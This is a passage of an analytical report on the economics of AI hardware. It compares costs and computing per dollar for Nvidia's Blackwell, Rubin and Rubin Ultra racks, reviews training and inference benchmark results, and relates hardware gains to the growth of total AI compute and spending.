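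Bernstein estimates that memory and storage together cost $3.2 million per rack, compared with about $2 million at older prices. The $1.2 million difference is 13% of the rack's cost and buys no extra computing. Without it, the rack would cost about $7.9 million, close to the widely reported $8 million, a figure Bernstein says relied on outdated memory prices.

Rubin racks can also have more CPU memory, up to 54 terabytes compared with 17 in a GB300 rack, according to Nvidia. Both have 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per GPU, while the GB200 had about two-thirds as much.

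Bank of America's estimates point to a smaller effect. They put the rack's price at $3 million for Blackwell and $6 million for Rubin, while the high-bandwidth memory in it rises from $156,000 to $382,000. The extra $226,000 for memory is less than 8% of the $3 million increase. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026), which reports these estimates, attributes the higher price of the new racks mainly to high-bandwidth memory, but the figures don't support that for Rubin.

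That percentage is higher if Nvidia adds its usual profit to the memory. At a 75% margin, each extra dollar spent on memory adds four dollars to the price, so $226,000 becomes about $0.9 million, or 30% of the increase. The estimate also leaves out the CPUs' memory and assumes $18.40 per gigabyte for the GPUs' memory, about a third of Bernstein's price for 2027.

Nvidia's profit margin on memory may be changing. In *AI Value Capture*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) explain that GB300 boards come with the CPUs' memory soldered on, and that Nvidia sells this memory at a margin of about 75%. On Rubin, the memory plugs into sockets, so Nvidia can price it separately. They estimate that it costs Nvidia about $10 per gigabyte and consider a 60% margin reasonable. At that margin, a buyer would pay about $1.35 million for 54 terabytes, compared with about $2.2 million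 at a 75% margin.

Memory prices also affect chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* predicts that memory's share of those costs will rise further in 2026 across accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It reports that about $25 billion of the $190 billion in capital spending Microsoft plans for a year, or about 13%, will pay for higher component prices rather than more equipment.

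### From a rack to a gigawatt

Data-centre builders often compare costs per gigawatt of electrical capacity, because electricity limits how many racks a site can run. Bernstein assumes that a Rubin rack uses 220 kilowatts and that racks use 78% of a site's electricity. A one-gigawatt site can then run about 3,557 racks, which cost $32.3 billion. Buildings, land, and electrical and cooling equipment add about $15 billion, for a total of $47.3 billion.

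Bernstein's figure for a Blackwell site is $40.5 billion per gigawatt, so the cost rises by 17% with Rubin. (A later passage in the article gives 9% for the Rubin generation without explaining the difference.) Higher memory and storage prices add $1.2 million per rack, or about $4.3 billion per gigawatt, which is 63% of the $6.8 billion rise. At the older prices, a Rubin site would cost only about 6% more than a Blackwell site.

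Nishball and colleagues found that cost per watt rose only 2%, from $37.40 for the GB300 to $38.10 for Rubin. They wrote in May, before Bernstein's report, and assumed lower memory prices. They also compared Rubin with the GB300, while Bernstein's figures match a GB200 rack, as the next calculations show.

Cost per gigawatt is a poor measure of value on its own, because a site costs more when its owner fits more chips into it. Bernstein's assumptions imply about 256,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts implies 400,000 per gigawatt if their power is limited. At the same rack price and building cost, that site would cost about $66 billion but contain 56% more GPUs.

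Electricity is also a small part of the cost in Bernstein's estimates. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Bernstein considers high, electricity for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion a year, compared with $7.9 billion a year for the $47.3 billion spread over six years. These estimates are consistent with Del Sozzo et al.'s suspicion that hardware purchases increasingly dominate the lifetime cost of computing.

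Power adds more to a site's cost than the electricity bill, because the building must also be able to supply the power and remove the heat. Each watt of site capacity requires about $15 of construction and uses about $8 of electricity over six years. Together these make up 41% of the site's six-year cost, while electricity alone makes up 14%. A chip that does more work per watt therefore saves money on buildings as well as electricity.

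This changes the case for running chips at higher power. In the earlier example, Blackwell's last 200 watts cost about $175 a year in electricity and provided computing worth about $3,300. If the owner has to build the capacity for those 200 watts, construction adds at least $3,000. The extra speed is a bargain only if the site already has spare power, or if the owner also counts the extra work that the rest of the rack does when its chips run faster.

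### Computing per dollar from Blackwell to Rubin

According to 卜, a Rubin rack reaches 2,520 PFLOP/s in FP8 and a Blackwell rack reaches 720, a gain of 3.5 times. The FP8 label is wrong according to Nvidia's specifications, which give Rubin's dense peak as 2,520 PFLOP/s in FP4 and 1,260 in FP8. For the Blackwell GB200 rack, Nvidia lists 720 PFLOP/s as both the dense FP4 peak and the sparse FP8 peak. The dense FP8 peak is half that, 360 PFLOP/s, which matches the 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*.

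The 3.5-fold gain over the GB200 is nevertheless correct, since the dense ratio is 3.5 in both FP4 (2,520 ÷ 720) and FP8 (1,260 ÷ 360). The dense FP4 gain over the GB300 is only 2.3-fold, because a GB300 rack reaches 1,080 PFLOP/s.

The article also wrongly labels the computing total for a gigawatt "FP16 sparse." Its Rubin total of about 8,960 EFLOP/s (thousands of PFLOP/s) is for dense FP4, since it equals 3,557 racks at 2,520 PFLOP/s each. The Blackwell total of 4,269 EFLOP/s implies about 5,930 racks at 720 PFLOP/s each, and therefore about 132 kilowatts per rack.

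With the labels corrected, dense FP4 speed per billion dollars rises 1.8-fold in Bernstein's figures, from 105.5 to 189.3 EFLOP/s. The same method works for other formats and for the estimates from Bank of America and SemiAnalysis. All the speeds in the next table are dense peaks.

| Source of the cost estimate | What the dollars buy | FP4 | FP8 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Whole site, Rubin ÷ GB200 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
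| Bank of America | Rack, Rubin ÷ GB200 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.8 |
| Nishball and colleagues | Five-year rental, Rubin ÷ GB300 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The estimates agree closely on FP4, even though Bernstein puts the cost of a rack 50% higher than Bank of America does. Bernstein also counts the building, whose cost per gigawatt rises less than the price of the racks, and a Rubin site holds fewer racks. The GB300 row shows a smaller gain in FP4 and a larger one in FP8 because the GB300 improved only FP4.

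Rubin offers about 20% less FP16 computing per dollar than the GB200 by both Bernstein's and Bank of America's estimates, and slightly more than the GB300 by SemiAnalysis' figures. At these prices, developers who still need 16-bit arithmetic would gain little or nothing from the new generation. Memory bandwidth per dollar rises by about a quarter on Bernstein's figures, so work limited by bandwidth also gains much less than you would expect from the FP4 peak.

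The GB200 first appeared in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024, and Rubin's first large sales came about 21 months later. A 1.8-fold gain over that time is about 40% a year, which is below the 49% average for 2023 to 2025 but within that average's margin of error. At the chip level, Rubin would score between 3.3 and 4.2 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on whether the $55,000 price includes memory. Since the GB300 scores 2.33, the average should rise quickly again as buyers switch to Rubin, then level off as it did with Hopper.

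### How much depends on Nvidia's pricing

SemiAnalysis estimates that a cloud company would need to charge $4.92 an hour for a Rubin GPU to earn the same return as on a GB300, about 15.6% a year over five years. That works out to $0.28 an hour for each PFLOP/s of dense FP8 compute, compared with about $0.70 to rent a GB300.

A customer who cares only about FP8 speed could therefore pay up to $12.25 an hour for a Rubin GPU before a GB300 became the better choice. Nvidia and the cloud companies decide how much of the gap between $4.92 and $12.25 to keep. Nishball and colleagues argued that Nvidia could raise the price of its servers by about 40%. If rents rose in proportion, that alone would cut the gain in FP8 computing per dollar from 2.5-fold to about 1.8-fold.

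Rents on old chips can also rise. By May 2026, a one-year contract for an H100 cost 40% more than at the low point in October 2025, according to the same article, so a dollar of rent bought about 29% less computing. Epoch AI's series does not capture such changes, because it uses purchase prices and ends in 2025.

Nvidia's costs have since begun to rise faster than its prices. It expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter after October 2026 (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). If the margin falls from 74.8% to 71.5%, production costs will rise 13%, from 25.2 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027. If Nvidia raises prices to restore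 its margin, the gains in the table above will shrink.

### The $21 million rack

Bank of America estimates that a Rubin Ultra rack will be priced at $21 million. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian news report, compares this with about $4 million for Blackwell Ultra and $6 million to $9 million for Rubin. But the Rubin Ultra rack has 144 GPUs instead of 72, so the price per GPU, including its share of the rack, rises from about $83,000 to $146,000 on the bank's estimates.

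Each Rubin Ultra GPU also has twice the memory of a Rubin GPU. The rack's high-bandwidth memory would cost about $1.5 million, or 7% of the total, at $18.49 per gigabyte, and $4.4 million at Bernstein's 2027 price of $53. The $21 million total may therefore be too low, because it uses the bank's lower memory price for a product that Nvidia plans to sell in 2027.

If each GPU is twice as fast as Rubin in dense FP4, as the corrected peak of 70,000 TFLOP/s suggests, the rack would have four times the speed for 3.5 times the price. Computing per dollar would rise about 14%, compared with 75% from Blackwell to Rubin on the same bank's estimates. Most of the extra speed would come from buying more silicon at nearly the same price per unit of computing. The estimate depends on a speed that Nvidia has not yet confirmed and on memory prices a year ahead. A rack price 14% higher would remove the gain.

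## Performance measured on real workloads

Estimates of computing per dollar, like those for Rubin Ultra, rely on peak speeds, but no workload runs at the peak. What a buyer gets is

useful speed = peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload reaches. A chip with twice the peak gives less than twice the output if its memory or software can't keep up. It gives more than twice if it removes whatever was holding the old chip back. In recent tests, Nvidia's newest chips have usually gained less in training than their peak speeds imply, while gains in inference have often been much larger.

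### Training speed and its cost

The same chips can train much faster after a year of software work. According to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) reached 34% of their 16-bit peak in January 2024 and 54% that December. In FP8, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. FP8 has twice the peak speed, but the chips reached a smaller share of it, so in December training in FP8 was only about 1.5 times as fast as in 16 bits.

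New hardware has to increase performance by at least as much as it increases cost. SemiAnalysis calculated in August 2025 that a GB200 needed 1.6 times the performance of an H100 to break even on total cost of ownership. At the time, nobody was using GB200s for the largest training runs because the software was immature and the racks were unreliable.

A similar calculation is now possible for Rubin. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, and companies may choose their number formats. In the November 2026 round, Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300 on seven models, using equal numbers of GPUs. The last column below divides Rubin's speedup by its relative cost, using Ibarra and colleagues' estimates of $3.57 an hour to own and run a Rubin GPU and $2.36 for a GB300.

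| Model trained | GPUs | Speed, Rubin ÷ GB300 | Training per dollar, Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B (language) | 1,024 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language) | 72 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss 20B (language) | 64 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 72 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

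Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 2.3 times the GB300's and its FP8 peak is 3.5 times, but every model gained less than either figure. On most of these tests, a dollar bought about as much training on Rubin as on the GB300. If the GB300 runs at its maximum of 1,400 watts, Rubin does more training per watt on all seven tests when it is set to 1,800 watts, but only on DeepSeek-V3 when it is set to 2,300 watts.

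These are Rubin's first training results, and Nvidia reports that newer software has since shortened three of the tests. DeepSeek-V3, which gained the most, is the largest model in the table. It is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026), a Russian report on the previous round, says it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Many leading open-weight models have this design, so the DeepSeek-V3 result may be the best guide to large training runs.

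### Why generating tokens is slow

The first phase of inference, prefill (reading the prompt), mostly needs arithmetic. Memory usually limits the second phase, decode, because the chip must reread the model's weights and the user's KV cache for each token it generates. In practice, chips fall well short of even the speed their memory bandwidth would allow.

In FP8 tests, GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, ran far below the speed that memory bandwidth allows. It reads about 42 gigabytes of weights for each token. A server with eight B200s can read 64,000 gigabytes per second, so it could generate at most about 1,520 tokens per second for one user, even ignoring the KV cache. The fastest FP8 result with ordinary software and an 8,000-token prompt was 114 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. That test used B300s, which have the same memory bandwidth, and reached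 7% of the limit.

Most of the shortfall comes from delays that extra bandwidth doesn't reduce. Ordinary software runs a model as thousands of small programs, and the chip loses time starting each one and waiting for the others to finish. SemiAnalysis notes that memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while the delay before data arrive hasn't improved. TileRT, which combines the small programs into one, reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, but it can serve only one user at a time.

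Serving many users together makes better use of the chip but makes each user wait longer. In one configuration SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A comparison of two chips is therefore of little use unless it gives the speed each user receives.

### What linked GPUs and larger memories add

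SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), which repeatedly tests open-weight models on Nvidia and AMD hardware as the software changes. Some of its results come close to isolating the effect of the links between GPUs. The B200 and GB200 use the same silicon, and the GB200's peak performance is only about 11% higher, but B200s come in servers of eight, while a GB200 rack links 72. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that on DeepSeek R1, at 60 tokens per second per user, each GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200.

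The larger group helps because DeepSeek R1 is a mixture of experts with about 670 billion weights. If 40 GPUs work in five groups of eight, each group must hold and read its own copy of the weights. Sharing one copy among 32 GPUs means each reads only about 21 billion weights, which leaves more bandwidth and memory for users. The GPUs must then exchange data constantly, so it helps to keep them in one rack, where the links carry about nine times as much data as the network between servers.

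At 130 tokens per second per user, the GB200's advantage had almost disappeared, and its tokens cost more than the B200's. At such speeds the system serves few users, so the work fits on eight GPUs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that the eight-GPU servers also gave better value than the racks for a different model, MiniMax M3. The software that assigns requests to GPUs had become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the code needed to spread that model over a whole rack.

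Extra memory can also bring a more than proportional return. The B300 has about 50% more memory than the B200, but when Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on both, the B300 servers had room for 43 million tokens of KV cache, compared with 22 million on the B200 servers. The model's weights take up roughly 800 gigabytes in a 4-bit format on both servers, so nearly all the added memory was available for the cache. The B300 servers retrieved 91% of the earlier text from fast memory while handling 384 coding sessions at once, compared with 73% for the B200 servers with 196 sessions. The two performed similarly per dollar, although the B300 could reach a higher maximum output.

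### Measured gains from Hopper to Blackwell

The next table shows inference results for the change from Hopper to Blackwell. The first three rows, from Patel and colleagues, use prompts of fixed length. The other rows measure coding agents, which call the model many times with a growing history. The Qwen result comes from Quilici and colleagues. TechDefused reported the last result, which is from AgentPerf, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis that counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt of measured power while keeping responses fast enough.

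| New and old system | Model and format | Tokens per second per user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and H100 | DeepSeek R1, FP4 and FP8 | 40 | 9.7× per dollar |
| GB300 rack and H100 | DeepSeek R1, FP4 and FP8 | 116 | 100× per GPU, 65× per dollar |
| GB300 rack and H100 | DeepSeek R1, FP8 on both | best case | 65× per GPU |
| B300 and H100 | Qwen3.5 397B, FP4 on the B300 | best case | 12× per dollar |
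| GB300 rack and H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | set minimum | up to 20× per megawatt |

All of these gains are larger than the increases in the chips' specifications. The GB300's FP4 peak is 7.6 times the H100's FP8 peak, and its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. In 2026, Patel and colleagues concluded that Nvidia had promised too little when it claimed a 30-fold gain in inference in 2024. SemiAnalysis had criticised that claim in 2024, when it looked like an exaggeration.

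But the 100-fold figure comes from a speed at which the H100 performs especially badly. In FP8, DeepSeek R1's weights take up about 670 gigabytes, and eight H100s together have only 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model must run across several servers connected by a slower network. As the required speed rises, the H100s can serve fewer and fewer users, which makes the ratio very large. Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of DeepSeek R1 offered about 35 tokens per second, so the 9.7-fold gain is closer to what ordinary users would have seen.

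The gain from newer hardware also depends on the model. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites InferenceX results in which the GB300 did up to 20 times as much work per watt as Hopper on GLM 5.1, but only up to 10 times as much on Kimi K2.6. Quilici and colleagues found that the older H200 was competitive with the B200 in performance per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 Pro for few users.

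The speedups from the GB200 to the GB300 also did not match the chips' specifications. The two have the same FP8 peak, but the GB300 ran DeepSeek R1 up to 1.5 times as fast in FP8. In FP4, where its peak is 1.5 times as high, it ran only 1.1 times as fast. Patel and colleagues suggest that the software was not yet fully tuned for the GB300. On GLM 5.3 in FP4, at 240 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis lists the GB200 at 5,081 tokens per second per GPU and the GB300 at 4,925. A million tokens cost $0.10 on the GB200 and $0.13 on the GB300.

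### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. Li combined it with chip sales data to estimate that the industry's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing.

Dividing one figure by the other shows that each unit of 8-bit computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is possible because chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in other ways. A GB300, for instance, has the same 8-bit computing speed as a GB200 but 50% more memory. The index estimates what the hardware could do, not how many tokens companies produced. It also measures total capacity, so the 4.6-fold growth includes the effect of buying more chips and is not a gain per chip or per dollar.

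### Nvidia's tenfold claim for Rubin

Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin racks deliver up to ten times the inference throughput per watt of Blackwell at a tenth of the cost per token, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*. In July 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, published measurements showing that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 when both ran DeepSeek R1 in FP4.

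Ibarra and colleagues found that the gain in that test reached tenfold only at about 150 tokens per second per user, which by their estimate is about 50% faster than the "fast modes" that leading AI companies sell. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Most importantly, the GB200 ran software from 2025. They repeated the comparison with their own July 2026 results for Blackwell, and the table shows how much better Rubin did in each case.

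| Tokens per second per user | Per megawatt, against GB200 with 2025 software | Per dollar, against GB200 with 2025 software | Per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 | Per dollar, against Blackwell in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | under 3× at low speeds | just over 2× at low speeds | about 2× | about 1.5× (GB200) |
| 150 | about 10× | nearly 8× | between 2× and 4× | between 1.5× and 3× (GB200) |
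| 200 | about 6× | 5× | about 4× | 3× (GB200) |
| 300 | GB200 too slow | GB200 too slow | 5.4× | 5× (GB300) |

The claim about power therefore holds for one model at one speed, compared with year-old software. On SemiAnalysis' cost estimates, the gain per dollar never reaches tenfold, because a Rubin GPU costs 1.9 times as much per hour as a GB200. A buyer in July 2026 could expect roughly twice the output per megawatt from Rubin as from a GB300 at ordinary speeds. The 5.4-fold gain at 300 tokens per second has the same explanation as the 100-fold gain over the H100, because 300 tokens per second is the GB300's top speed.

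The test may also have understated Rubin's strengths. Ibarra and colleagues point out that DeepSeek R1 is small by current standards and that Rubin's faster memory should help more with models of several trillion parameters and long agent sessions. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* later reported larger gains for such work, with Rubin delivering up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token on SemiAnalysis' agent workload with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cost figure is surprising because Rubin costs slightly more per watt than Blackwell by most estimates, so the gain per dollar should be smaller than the gain per megawatt. The two maximums may come from different speeds, or Nvidia may have assumed lower prices.

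Provisional results from a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, give more detail on a gain of this size. Nvidia (2026) compared the two systems on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user.

| | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Requests served at once | 48 | 1,024 | 21 |
| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19 |
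| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW | 1.7 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 37 | 410 | 11 |

Each Rubin GPU handled 32 requests at a time, while each GB300 handled one. Rubin's peak FP4 speed is 2.3 times the GB300's, and its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high by Nvidia's current specification or 2.8 times by the earlier one. Both chips have the same amount of memory. These differences are too small to explain a 28-fold gain per GPU. Rubin's links are also faster, but much of the gain probably comes from software, or from comparing the systems at a speed the GB300 could barely sustain. Nvidia reports gains of five to ten times per kilowatt on the three models in the benchmark.

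### Gains from software on the same hardware

The GB200's improvement between 2025 and July 2026 helps separate the effect of software from that of hardware. At 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin's cost per token was one-fifth that of a GB200 with the older software and one-third that of a GB200 with the newer software. Better software had therefore reduced the GB200's cost per token by a factor of about 1.7. At 150 tokens per second, the newer software cut Rubin's cost advantage from nearly eightfold to at most threefold, so software accounts for a factor of at least 2.6.

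InferenceX recorded improvements on several other chips, all running DeepSeek R1. The figures are from Patel and colleagues.

| Hardware | Period | Gain in output per GPU from software |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, FP4 | December 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2× |
| B200, FP4 and FP8 | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2× at some speeds |
| GB200 rack | a little over one month | 1.2× at maximum output |
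| H200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | none |

The H200's performance didn't improve, because its software was already close to the theoretical limit for this work. Software for new chips and new models has more room to improve. A headline in SemiAnalysis' list of InferenceX articles reports a 100-fold improvement on DeepSeek V4 in the 26 days after the model's release, which mainly shows how badly the software ran at first.

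Some software also uses otherwise idle circuits. In multi-token prediction, a model predicts several tokens ahead and checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Patel and colleagues found that this cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 in FP4 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one configuration. The benefit is smaller when a chip serves many users, because it then has less unused arithmetic capacity.

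It is uncertain whether software gains of this kind will continue. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so tuning a given model on a given chip eventually stops improving performance. A new design gives engineers more to improve, but part of that work only recovers performance that was missing at launch. Ibarra and colleagues note that engineers had to rewrite Hopper's programs for Blackwell, while Rubin can run Blackwell's. They expect Rubin to improve as its software matures, as Blackwell did, but it might improve less because it starts with better software. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, will again need new programs.

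### Workloads that public benchmarks miss

InferenceX tests open-weight models on publicly available software, while the largest AI companies run private models on their own software. Its fixed-length tests use random text and don't reuse earlier results, so they can't show how well a system handles long conversations. SemiAnalysis created the agent workload to address this, but the original recordings came from 393 sessions in which its own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the recordings keep the length and timing of requests but leave out their content.

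*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the amount of arithmetic needed per unit of memory bandwidth or capacity varies widely between uses such as chatbots and agents that operate a computer. A chip that does well on coding sessions could therefore be poor value for a chatbot or another kind of agent.

Benchmark results also depend on who prepares the software. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* criticises other benchmarks because companies often submit software that is built for the test and that customers don't use. InferenceX mostly uses standard versions, although Nvidia and AMD engineers help tune them. In MLPerf Training, Nvidia hardware accounted for 80% of the November 2026 results in the main category, and no other company's hardware had results for all seven models.

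The tests that Quilici and colleagues ran in August 2026 left out some widely used systems, including Amazon's Trainium chips, which run Claude Code according to Patel and colleagues. The results therefore show how Nvidia and AMD chips handle Claude Code's requests, but not how well Trainium handles them.

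## How fast AI compute is growing, set against hardware gains

By most measures, hardware has delivered about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing per dollar or per watt each year as the year before. The industry's total compute has grown faster, so buyers have spent more money and used more electricity. How much more depends on which of several growth rates for total compute one uses.

### What each growth rate counts

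The rates in this table all come from Epoch AI, which publishes the first two on its dashboard, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train one frontier language model | 5× | since 2020 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× | since 2024, after about 6× in 2023 |
| Total computing power of AI chips (older estimate) | 3.3× | since 2022 |
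| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3× (doubling every 7 months) | since August 2024 |

The training figure describes single runs, and a run's size is a product:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × length of the run

A training run's compute can therefore grow fivefold without five times as many chips. Outsiders rarely know all four numbers, because AI companies usually keep them secret. Outsiders can instead estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of training text, counting about six operations per parameter for each token. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Both methods involve guesswork when a company discloses neither the chips it used nor the model's size. Outsiders also can't tell from a count of operations which number format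 the run used.

According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, chipmakers often don't disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. It then converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents, counting an A100, for instance, as 0.32 of an H100. The ratios in Epoch AI's published table match the chips' peak dense 8-bit speeds, so the measure leaves out any extra speed from FP4.

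### Why growth in sales fell from 6 to 2.5

The same table shows how quickly the 2023 surge faded. It has no figures for AMD, Huawei or Amazon before 2024, so the comparison below covers only Nvidia and Google.

| Quarter | Compute sold (thousands of H100-equivalents) | Same quarter a year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 693 | 117 | 5.9× |
| Q2 2024 | 824 | 245 | 3.4× |
| Q3 2024 | 1,015 | 394 | 2.6× |

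Including the other three companies would raise the first growth figure to 7.9, but only because their data in the table begins that quarter. Most of the surge came from one product that started from a small base. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 551,000 H100s and H200s a year later.

The older estimate of 3.3 differs from 2.5 mainly because it covers a different period. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 averages about 3.3. Epoch AI presented the older estimate as growth in total computing capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted the trend to the compute sold each quarter.

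The stock of installed chips can grow faster than sales. Adding up the table's figures for Nvidia and Google since the start of 2022 gives about 1.0 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2023 and 4.1 million a year later. The stock quadrupled in that year while quarterly sales grew only 2.6-fold, because sales in 2022 were so small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to the same rate.

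Sales growth may have slowed further since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this but says it isn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, for which Nvidia had recorded no revenue by the end of July 2026. Rubin brought in $20 billion the next quarter. Shipments from Google's suppliers can also change the total noticeably. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so each chip was about 1.2 times as powerful on average.

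### Dividing growth between hardware and spending

Growth in compute sold equals growth in spending on chips times growth in computing per dollar. Compute sold has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, and computing per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year in the price-performance series described earlier. Real spending on chips must therefore have grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), with a range of 1.5 to 1.8 given the uncertainty in the price-performance figure.

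The two inputs don't match perfectly, because the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and the sales trend in 2024. The 1.49 figure also uses each chip's best number format, while H100-equivalents use 8-bit speeds. Measured in 8 bits, computing per dollar would have improved more slowly, so spending must have grown faster to account for the same sales trend.

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, provides a rough check on the chip data. It quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and February 2026, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which means it grew about 1.6 times a year. That is close to the 1.7 implied by the chip data, although the spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

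Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, so operations per dollar have grown about 1.4-fold a year. This gain can come from higher utilisation and shorter number formats as well as cheaper chips.

An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Performance thus grew 2.5 times a year and purchase cost grew 1.9 times, which implies that performance per dollar grew 1.3 times a year. The number of chips in these machines grew 1.6 times a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. Performance per chip therefore rose by almost 60% a year, while cost per chip, including its share of the rest of the machine, rose by almost 20%.

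| What grew | Compute | Spending or power | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.7× spending (derived) | 1.49× per dollar |
| Frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 3.5× cost | 1.4× per dollar (derived) |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 1.9× cost | 1.3× per dollar (derived) |
| Largest single site, since 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× power | 1.4× per watt (derived) |
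| OpenAI's data centres, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | 3× power | 1.3× per watt (derived) |

One research group produced nearly all the data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, every row shows that better hardware matters but that buyers would have had far less compute if they had relied on it alone.

Small differences in these rates become large over time. If the compute sold each quarter grew 2.5 times a year, it would be 98 times as large after five years, with better hardware contributing a factor of 7 and higher spending a factor of 13. If price-performance improved by only 20% a year, spending would have to grow 2.1 times a year to sustain the same growth, or 39-fold over five years. A hardware slowdown could thus triple the spending needed by the end of that period.

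The division doesn't show what caused the growth. Companies may spend more on chips because the chips have improved. If hardware gains had stopped in 2023, some of the spending would probably have stopped too, so hardware may have contributed more than the formula shows.

### How training can outgrow the industry

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5 times a year and the compute sold in new chips grows 2.5 times, the largest run doubles relative to new chips every year. This is possible partly because leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about 4 times a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's has grown about 3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Total spending on chips has grown 1.7 times a year.

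The largest training runs could keep taking a growing share of the world's AI compute for several more years. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in spring 2026 trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If they all ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would do that many operations in about one day, so a run of the same size lasting 100 days would occupy about 1% of them. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in six to seven years. Growth in training compute would have to slow to the growth rate of the total stock before then, even if chips kept improving at the present pace.

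### Electricity and the largest sites

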